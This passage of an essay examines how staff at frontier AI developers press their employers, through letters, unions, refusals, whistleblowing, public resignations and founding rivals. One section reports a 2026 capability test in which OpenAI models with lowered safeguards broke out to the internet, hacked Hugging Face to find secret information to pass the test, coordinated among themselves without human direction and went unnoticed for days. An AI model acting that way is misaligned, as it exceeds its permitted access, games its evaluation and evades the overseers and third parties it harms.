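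In February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter asking their own leaders to hold the same limits. The News International's *Google, OpenAI employees call for military AI restrictions* quotes their argument that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". More than 200 had signed by the time Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. In Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands*, several tech-worker groups, including the Alphabet Workers Union, called on their leaders and fellow tech workers to urge Congress to ban AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing.

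OpenAI and Google signed agreements with the Pentagon anyway. More than 600 Google employees had opposed their company's deal in another letter in April. Google has said its agreements include conditions on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but employees who have left say those conditions are weaker than the company claims.

In July 2026, a much larger share of frontier staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. Before OpenAI fired her, Wang counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier laboratory employees, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. But Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed it (Fortune, 2026). Signing a letter that your chief executive has signed carries little risk, and this one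 demanded nothing of the employers.

| Letter | Signatories | Approximate share | What the employer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | about 4,000 | 5% of Google | Let the contract lapse and published limits |
| DeepMind, military contracts, 2024 | nearly 200 | 5% of DeepMind | Kept the contracts |
| Google and OpenAI, military limits, February 2026 | over 200 at first | 0.1% of the two companies | Both made Pentagon deals |
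| Google, classified work, April 2026 | over 600 | 0.3% of Google | Signed the deal |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,386 | 8–10% of frontier laboratories | Leaders signed too |

The size of the protest cannot explain the results by itself. About the same share of DeepMind's staff signed the 2024 letter there as had signed the Maven letter at Google, but the DeepMind letter won nothing. The shares for Google as a whole are also misleadingly low, because most of its employees do not build AI. How much the company wanted the work probably mattered more. In 2018 Google gave up a small contract at a time when it could present itself as a company that avoided war. By 2026 several competitors had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and the government had punished the one that refused.

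Google had also become quicker to dismiss protesters. In 2024 it fired 28 employees over protests against Nimbus, including sit-ins at its offices. It had taken no comparable action against the employees who signed the Maven letter.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft employees won a concession in 2025 with the help of journalists. A staff group called No Azure for Apartheid, named after Microsoft's cloud service, wanted the company to end its contracts with the Israeli military. Its petition gathered more than 1,500 signatures, equal to less than 1 per cent of the workforce of about 228,000. Members also interrupted company events. In May 2025, Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

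In August the Guardian, working with the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, reported that the Israeli intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft ordered a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, and credited the Guardian's reporting. Microsoft kept its other contracts with Israel.

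This change in practice affected a customer, though Unit 8200 had reportedly already moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers and planned to use Amazon's. The protesters had made the subject embarrassing for Microsoft well before August, and the journalists drew on leaked documents and sources inside the company. But Microsoft acted only after the newspaper published specific evidence of conduct that broke its terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Staff who could document a breach of a company rule had far more effect than those who petitioned against the contracts in general.

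Microsoft fired two employees in October 2024 after a vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza, and four more in August 2025 after protests on its campus that included a sit-in in Smith's office. The concession came a month later and did not include rehiring the fired protesters.

### Unions

A union can outlast a campaign because it has members, officials and sometimes a legal right to negotiate. If the company breaks a promise, the union can press it again. The people who signed the Maven letter had no organised way to do that. But a union needs enough colleagues to join and stay attentive for years.

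DeepMind's London staff have gone furthest. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union there voted to seek recognition jointly with another union, Unite, which would oblige their employer to negotiate with the unions. The vote was 98 per cent in favour, but it was held among the union's members, not all DeepMind employees (Fortune, 2026). The organisers wanted Google to end US and Israeli military use of its AI, restore the weapons commitment, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds.

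Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Kelly's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (2026) reports that in November the company agreed to let a third union, Prospect, speak to Google's staff across the UK. Such access helps a union recruit members but doesn't give it the power to negotiate.

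About 1,200 DeepMind employees are due to vote on union recognition. Nwaneke (2026), in *Employment Rights Act 2025*, explains that a union now needs only a majority of those who vote. Previously it also needed the support of 40 per cent of everyone it would represent, which at DeepMind would have meant about 480 votes. If 600 people vote, 301 will be enough. The organisers hope for a turnout above half, since a union that few people voted for would find it hard to threaten a strike.

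Winning the ballot would not give them their main demands. The law would oblige Google to negotiate over pay, hours and holiday, but DeepMind's lawyers argue that staff cannot use the process to negotiate over which contracts or technologies they work on. Lewis Silkin's *Trade Union Recognition* (2026) lists the allocation of work among the subjects that a voluntary agreement can cover, so a recognised union could bargain for ethical limits such as a right of refusal, but Google could reject them. Even if Google agreed, courts could not usually enforce the agreement, and the union's last resort would be a strike.

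Employees in the United States have been slower to form unions. In September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. According to The Irish Times, its founders want stronger safeguards and want to help workers collectively hold companies to their safety commitments. Amodei called for slower development later that week, but the Coalition was too new to deserve much credit, and many employees had been urging executives to make such a call since Coxon's post.

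By late November it was supporting employees who wanted to organise and studying which legal form would suit them. It has not publicly won a concession from any developer or published a membership figure that could be used to estimate its share of the workforce.

Astral Codex Ten argues that an employee group may not need formal recognition. US labour law protects two or more employees who act together over their working conditions, and a company cannot legally fire them for joining a group or planning demands. But these protections generally exclude supervisors, a company may replace strikers permanently, and a strike over a danger to the public may not be protected if it has no clear link to working conditions. The essay's main argument is that a developer would hesitate to fire dozens of scarce researchers worth tens of millions of dollars each. That is plausible for a large group, but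 OpenAI has fired three researchers at once.

### Refusing particular work

An employee can stay and decline one project. This works when the project depends on a task that few people can do. In 2018 a group of Google engineers refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps a customer's data physically separate from everyone else's, because Google needed it to win sensitive military contracts. Managers postponed the feature. Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon covers classified networks, so the refusal delayed this kind of business but did not end it.

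When an employee refuses a task, the manager often gives it to someone else, so the objector avoids doing the work but the project doesn't change. Refusing can also count as misconduct if the employee has no contractual right to do so. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on electricity grids, used sick leave and holiday to stop working after Google announced its classified contract in April 2026. After resigning in October, she told interviewers that petitions had not been enough and that staff should have gone on strike, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. DeepMind organisers have discussed a "research strike", in which staff would still come to work but stop improving Gemini.

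Employees at different companies could also coordinate their refusals. When staff object to building a dangerous system, developers usually answer that a competitor will build it first. An Astral Codex Ten essay describes a scenario in which OpenAI's employees refuse to work on a hard-to-monitor design while Anthropic's employees promise to strike if their company builds it. Neither company could then use the other as an excuse, though the excuse would return if a third company went ahead. Such a pact may be on the edge of legality, according to the essay, and nobody has tried one.

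### Reporting to a regulator

A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish a worker for making. It needs evidence, a recipient the law recognises and a concern the law covers. For much of AI safety, the hardest requirement to meet is a concern the law covers, because releasing a risky model might not break any law.

California has filled part of this gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report their employer's violations of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power over the matter. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over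 $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The largest developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

The Act does not protect an engineer on an ordinary product team, or someone who warns a journalist or an independent evaluator. It is therefore unclear whether Korbak's contact with METR would have qualified, whatever he told it. Other laws may help, including those protecting people who report securities fraud, but they mostly require a suspected breach of law. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

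British law protects disclosures about a wider range of subjects, including dangers to health and safety, crimes and breaches of legal duties, if the worker reasonably believes that disclosure is in the public interest. It also cancels any contract term insofar as the term would prevent a protected disclosure, as IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* explains. Staff may still obey an unenforceable term because they would have to risk a legal fight to find out whether it applied to them.

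Protecting employees from punishment for making a report also does not oblige anyone to act on it. The DeepMind researcher Andreas Kirsch says that he challenged the lifetime ban on criticism in a formal protected disclosure in September 2026 and that nothing changed. He resigned, and he published the clause on 21 October, the same day Liguori described it to the BBC. Nine days later a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who left. Google then removed the lifetime restriction for new recruits, and by December it was looking at amending existing contracts.

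An employee considering a disclosure should see a lawyer before complaining to a manager, because the complaint may later identify them as the source. The nonprofit Psst gives technology workers confidential legal advice. Astral Codex Ten recommends contacting it from a personal device that the employer cannot monitor.

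## Resigning, in silence or in public

When petitions and internal complaints fail, an employee can still resign. The company loses that person's work, and a public resignation may also prompt outsiders and previously quiet colleagues to speak up. But the company also loses someone who might have objected to its next bad decision.

### How a departure puts pressure on a company

A researcher who resigns quietly affects the company almost entirely by depriving it of their skill, so the resignation matters little if they are easy to replace. Managers also have to guess why they left. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking Anthropic's recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterwards, he writes. He is praising his own strategy, but someone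 who leaves quietly for a competitor could just as easily tell their old employer which of the competitor's practices drew them there.

A public resignation can also give outsiders information. Sometimes they get a new document or fact. More often they learn only that someone who has seen the work up close is frightened, and they have reason to be suspicious, because talk of a dangerously powerful product can also advertise it. A resignation that costs the leaver a lot of money is harder to dismiss. Economists call this a costly signal. It persuades because people who didn't believe the message would rarely give up so much money to send it.

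Suppose an outsider thinks a researcher who sounds worried about AI is equally likely to be sincere or pretending. Suppose also that one in 20 sincere researchers would give up valuable shares over the danger, but only one in 400 pretenders would. If the researcher gives up the shares, the odds of sincerity rise from 1:1 to 20:1. The sacrifice is much weaker evidence that the danger is real, since sincere people can be wrong.

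Resignations can also embolden colleagues who privately agree but don't want to be the only one to speak. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the arithmetic in 1978. If one of ten worried employees will speak whatever happens, another will speak once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to nine, then all ten end up speaking. But if the employee who was waiting for one colleague waits for two instead, only one person speaks, although the ten are as worried as before. Two very similar resignations can therefore differ greatly in their effect, and the person resigning can't know beforehand how many colleagues will speak.

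In a coordinated exit, several people leave together, so colleagues can't cover for them all and managers can't blame the departures on one employee's grievance. The group has the most leverage before it goes, so a threat to leave unless a clear demand is met is more effective than leaving. Coordinated exits are hard to organise because members' shares vest on different dates and the company may hear of the plan early. The nearest case at a frontier developer is the group that left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, though they left to build a competitor.

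Every form of exit also changes who remains. If 20 of a company's 100 researchers would oppose a risky release and ten of those resign, opponents fall from 20 per cent of the researchers to 11 per cent. New recruits may not restore the balance, especially after a public resignation, because they will have applied despite the resigner's warning.

### OpenAI's departures in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its founders, and Jan Leike. Both resigned in the same week of May 2024. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe systems. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power.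 Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised share.

OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved its remaining members to other groups. Later that month it created a board safety committee that included Altman. Leike joined Anthropic, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, did the same in August. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, said that by then about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term dangers of AI at OpenAI had left. In October Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for very powerful AI, also resigned, and OpenAI disbanded his team too. The departures did not get the safety staff more computing power or authority, and they left fewer people inside the company to ask for either.

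They did expose how OpenAI treated people who left. On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it or disclose that the promise existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, which for some people was worth more than everything else they owned. Kokotajlo had refused and expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

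Altman said the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. Piper then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. On 23 May the company told former employees that it would not cancel theirs. It also released them from the promise, unless their agreement bound both sides.

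This reform does well on the five questions. OpenAI gave up a real power over its critics six days after the first report, and the documents leave little doubt about the cause. Former employees could check the change because they received the releases. The reform also seems to have lasted, since Jacob Coxon still held OpenAI shares when he accused the company in 2026 of gambling with people's lives. Leike's complaint concerned something more important, but OpenAI could answer it with general assurances, whereas the exit agreements were on paper and almost nobody was willing to defend them.

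Two resignations in February 2026 had less effect. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, warned in a letter that "the world is in peril" and that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but did not say exactly why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, was more specific, resigning in a New York Times essay that criticised the company's advertising strategy and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Neither company is known to have changed its conduct as a result.

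### From the Hugging Face break-in to Coxon's resignation

The events that led to the September statements began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack with their safeguards lowered. The models found a flaw in another company's software, used it to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Metz reports in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that the models were looking for secret information that would help them pass the test.

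*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) gives the details from OpenAI's own report. The agents turned an internal software store into a message board and used it to coordinate without human direction. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until 19 July, and disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

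Employees told The Irish Times that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and that many agreed companies were building AI too fast. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter followed at the end of the month. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, partly in response to the letter, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' break-ins. On 26 August OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" and promised stricter isolation and monitoring for its tests. Two days later it began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model.

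Late in August, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to work on independent evaluation at METR. He shared most of Coxon's concerns and had more experience in safety work, but his departure drew far less attention.

Coxon resigned on 8 September. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text and other data. He had spent most of three years at OpenAI and four months at Anthropic. In seven posts on X he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities. He said that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but felt they had to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

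His claims were narrower than many of the headlines. He said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not say it was fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He told Mills (2026, *Scoop*) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors but expected racing companies to cut corners. He asked for more coordination between companies and suggested that they might need to stop improving their models' capabilities for a time (Mint, *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*).

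Coxon revealed no company secrets, and he rejects the label of whistleblower. He gave up money to be heard, leaving two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. But he kept his OpenAI shares, and with them a financial interest in one of the companies he was criticising. When a Stanford professor asked him in November why he hadn't given them up, he agreed that they were "blood money" and said that he liked money, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*.

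### Why this resignation spread

By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) compares this with about 6 million for Leike's resignation and 1 million for Sharma's. Paddo thinks Coxon's post drew more views because senior people still at the companies publicly agreed with him.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch at DeepMind said he feared AI would kill everyone.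 These are personal judgements and don't establish how large the danger is, but their agreement made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled junior employee.

The reaction fits Granovetter's model well, since many people already held the opinion and were waiting for others to voice it. One Anthropic employee told colleagues that "Jacob took the group chat public", The Irish Times reports. An earlier resignation may also have influenced Coxon, who noticed when Kokotajlo and other safety staff left OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. If so, a resignation may have some of its effect years later, when people are unlikely to credit it.

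Publicity also played a part. Paddo notes that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared, and that several AI-policy accounts shared the posts almost immediately. Some supporters of faster development concluded that the resignation was part of a plot to win regulation that would favour the largest companies. Coxon says he decided on his own to leave, then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Planned publicity would explain how the posts got their first readers, but it would hardly explain why Anthropic's own researchers endorsed them.

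### The statements of 12 September

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He had thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. But researchers could learn a great deal from current models, he wrote, and an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk.

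*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared, although he had not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed an hour and a half later. That evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction but that the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government.

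The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He agreed mainly about the danger. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon had also objected to private companies making such decisions on their own. Amodei wanted governments to get involved, but the only step he took immediately, admitting embedded evaluators, was one Anthropic designed for itself.

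### How much the resignation caused

The timing suggests that Coxon's resignation influenced the heads of four developers, who called for slower progress within four days of it. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face had already been public for seven weeks without prompting them to do so, and Benton's departure from the same company as Coxon about two weeks earlier had produced no such response. Between Coxon's resignation and the developers' call, his posts had also reached Congress, where members of both parties called for action with elections less than two months away.

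The essay's content suggests that events in July prompted it. Amodei wrote that he had changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and because the Hugging Face agents had shown what a more capable group might do. He did not give Coxon's resignation as a reason. The essay also took its central phrase from the July letter, which Amodei had signed. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Altman said pacing had been a main subject of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. Executives have an obvious reason to say that evidence, not a former employee, persuaded them, but the July letter and the training pauses did come before Coxon's posts.

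Staff pressure, which began in July and grew after Coxon resigned, connects the two explanations. Altman told a staff meeting that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its competitors.

The policy probably came from the July incident and the staff's reaction to it, and Coxon's resignation determined when the leaders announced it and how many people paid attention. Amodei might well have published something similar later in the autumn without the resignation, but it is less likely that Musk, Altman and Hassabis would all have endorsed it by that evening. Without the July incident, Coxon's warning might have had no more effect than Sharma's.

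### What the companies did next

Anthropic has done the most. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its security and safety work was not ready. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay let the company move staff to security, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

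Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any new model that advances the frontier before using it to improve its successors. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the minimum he recommends. He called the 14-day wait a first step that the company might extend.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise absurdly small. He supposes that Claude will go through six more generations between the start of full self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Even these totals overstate the delay, because older models can keep doing the research while the new one is held back.

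| Developer | Restraint since 12 September | New models, October to early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks; adopted a 14-day wait; paused general releases | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| OpenAI | Put off its share sale; agreed to admit evaluators | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Google | Hassabis endorsed the essay | Four Gemini 4 models |

The releases are hard to reconcile with the statements. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it within days. Companies may have trained some of these models before September, so models released in 2027 will be a better test of whether development has slowed. But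 companies can also hold back finished models, and none of the three seems to have held back much in October and early November.

Anthropic probably sacrificed something by delaying. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent early on the day of the announcement, though possibly for other reasons. OpenAI's postponed share sale is weaker evidence of sacrifice. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do, but Nolan had reported three days earlier that the sale was slipping towards 2027.

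Outsiders mostly have to take Anthropic's word for the delay, because they can't see when a company starts pretraining. Embedded evaluators could confirm it, though Mowshowitz writes that the developers have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. The delay will face its first real test soon if Google and OpenAI are ahead in January, because Anthropic will then have to decide whether its safety work is ready while its competitors are selling better models.

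### Whether Coxon should have stayed

At Stanford in November, Coxon said nobody had convinced him that leaving would have more impact than staying to do safety research, and that he might even return to a developer. His former job gave him little power over Anthropic's decisions. He had spent four months in pretraining, had no formal authority over safety, and could probably be replaced quickly. He almost certainly influenced the company more by leaving than he would have by staying for those same weeks.

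Other researchers who resign can't count on getting the attention Coxon did. Leike had led OpenAI's best-known safety team, and Sharma led a research group, yet their warnings reached far fewer people than Coxon's. A researcher can resign to start a public argument only once, with no assurance that it will work, and later resignations may attract less attention because the public has heard the warning before. Someone with real authority over a safety test also gives up more by leaving than Coxon did.

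A person who decides to go publicly can improve the odds:

- Before resigning, have a lawyer read the exit papers and the terms of any shares. Kokotajlo had to weigh his right to speak against most of his family's wealth.
- Make a specific claim that outsiders can check, if it is possible to do so legally. OpenAI changed its exit agreements within a week of their exposure.
- Ask for something the company could do by a particular date. Executives can agree with a general warning without changing anything.
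- Find out beforehand whether respected colleagues would confirm the account under their own names.
- Deal with any remaining shares in the company before being asked about them in public.

Coxon also told his Stanford audience that developers pay "lip service" to slowing down to prevent a mass exodus of staff. He offered no evidence about the executives' motives. But if he is right, the companies fear losing their current staff, who could attach conditions to staying.

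## Founding or funding a more careful rival

Some people leave one developer to start another, hoping to change the industry by competing in it. Anthropic is the largest such attempt so far. Its founders left OpenAI and set up a company that they wanted other developers, including OpenAI, to copy.

### The founders and their first investors

Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, the 2020 language model that preceded ChatGPT, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that he left after disagreements over the company's direction and approach to safety. In 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues.

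Their first large investors included people who feared advanced AI. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and later co-founded two organisations that work on threats to human survival, led a $124 million funding round in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose philanthropy has paid for much AI safety research, also invested. In April 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave to similar causes, led a $580 million round.

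These investors were probably much harder to replace than anyone who buys Anthropic's shares today, because the company had no product then and few ordinary investors would have put so much into it. Their money helped create a new frontier developer but gave them little lasting say over it. Google and Amazon soon invested far more. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and in 2024 its administrators sold its Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion. The largest buyer was an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi's government.

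Tallinn soon expressed doubts. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking developers to stop training models stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. That year he also told the news site Semafor that Anthropic cared more about safety than its competitors did, but that he wasn't sure it or anyone else should be working on something so dangerous. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which outscored GPT-4 on many standard tests. Moskovitz said that year that he had understood from Amodei that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. A founder's assurance doesn't bind the company, so an investor who is counting on restraint needs it in the contract.

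### How the race to the top works

Amodei bases his strategy for Anthropic on the claim that a careful developer at the frontier leads its competitors to copy its safety practices, which he calls a race to the top. The company first adopts a practice and shows that a business can adopt it and still succeed. Some recruits, customers and journalists then favour the company for this. Competitors notice that they are losing people or sales and adopt the practice too. Amodei compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because the competitors' managers don't need to care about safety. He adds that other companies can use Anthropic's published safety research, and that its public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry.

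His main evidence is that when recruits told competitors, at his request, that a practice had drawn them to Anthropic, the competitors took more interest in it. He says many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice. But he doesn't name a practice or a company, so outsiders can't check his account. Mowshowitz likes the method but worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead competitors to overestimate how much recruits value it. A competitor that discovered the mistake could drop the practice.

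Even if the account is accurate, competition for recruits should spread cheap practices that recruits can see, and do much less to spread delays. Suppose a competitor values each additional researcher at $20 million a year. A safety policy that costs $10 million and attracts two researchers is worth copying. But if delaying a model for six weeks costs the company $1 billion in sales, the delay would have to attract more than 50 researchers to be worthwhile. Amodei also wants legislation, and has written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

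### What competitors copied

The table gives the dates when Anthropic adopted five practices and when the first large competitor followed on each. A competitor that moved second may have had its own reasons.

| Practice | Anthropic | First to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
| Splitting a model's internal activity into readable features | October 2023 | OpenAI, June 2024 |
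| Stronger safeguards against biological weapons | May 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | February 2026 | Nobody; OpenAI and Google signed |
| Embedded evaluators | 12 September 2026 | OpenAI, the same day |

A safety framework is a developer's own policy tying safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of its models. Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, after OpenAI had done so, and Meta and xAI followed in February 2025, though xAI's was a draft. But the evaluator METR had helped to develop the idea and was promoting it to other developers. The British government had also asked developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Google DeepMind's framework came out four days before a second summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks by February 2025.

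Anthropic probably influenced the form of these policies and may have hastened OpenAI's. It also gave governments a working example to point to when they asked for more. But OpenAI had announced a team for this work in October 2023 and would probably have published something within months anyway. Meta and xAI had made a promise to governments, which explains their timing better than competition for recruits does.

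The case for Anthropic's influence is weaker in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Other researchers published much the same method for finding readable features a month before Anthropic did. Chris Olah, who leads this work at Anthropic, previously led it at OpenAI. If he had stayed, OpenAI might have made the same progress sooner.

OpenAI had another reason for its biological safeguards. Its own framework already called for them once a model passed a certain level of ability, and in June 2025 the company had warned that its next models might pass that level.

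Companies held back models before Anthropic existed. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for most of 2019, when Amodei and several of his future co-founders worked there. Anthropic delayed releasing its Mythos model in 2026, and in late September OpenAI held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Those results and the embarrassment of the Hugging Face break-in could explain OpenAI's decision.

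Embedded evaluators are the clearest case of copying. Altman promised them hours after Amodei did, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that his promise mirrored the first step of Amodei's plan. OpenAI had already let METR investigate the break-in, so it might have done something similar later, but it is unlikely to have chosen the same measure on the same day by chance. Musk praised the essay without offering evaluators at xAI. Experts told the Associated Press, in *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), that the two companies also appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight.

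OpenAI was the first to follow in all four cases where competitors copied Anthropic. This fits Amodei's account, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic for many of the same researchers. But none of these cases clearly shows a competitor accepting a large cost because Anthropic had done so first. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, which was expensive, its competitors took the work.

Good practice has also spread in the other direction. In July 2024, two months after journalists exposed OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, Anthropic gave up those it had put in some of its own severance agreements. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures showing how its pretraining had improved over time. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, it asked other developers to do the same so that the industry could measure its pace.

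### Whether another competitor speeds up the race

A new developer can make existing ones release models sooner and spend more on the next ones, because they have less time before someone overtakes them. Amodei acknowledges this tension, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

The release of ChatGPT illustrates the problem. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but did not release it, partly because it didn't want to speed up progress. According to The Atlantic, OpenAI's leaders heard that autumn that Anthropic was developing a chatbot and decided to release one quickly. They launched ChatGPT in November. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first and may still have hastened the product that set off the race. But OpenAI already had the technology, so it would probably have released a chatbot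 within months anyway.

Anthropic may also have drawn in people who would not otherwise have worked on making models more capable. The campaigner Mikhail Samin writes that dozens of people do such work there because they think it's good for Anthropic to be at the frontier, but would refuse the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He gives no source for the number. If he is right, a company with a reputation for being more careful can increase the total number of engineers speeding up AI.

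The most serious accusation against Anthropic is that it has pushed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with less and less human involvement, further than any other company. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* makes this claim and attributes the lead to Anthropic's concentration on models that write code. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude produced more than 80 per cent of the code the company was adopting. According to Fortune (2026), they also wrote that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. These figures show rapid change at Anthropic, but supporting the claim that it has gone furthest would require comparable figures from OpenAI and Google.

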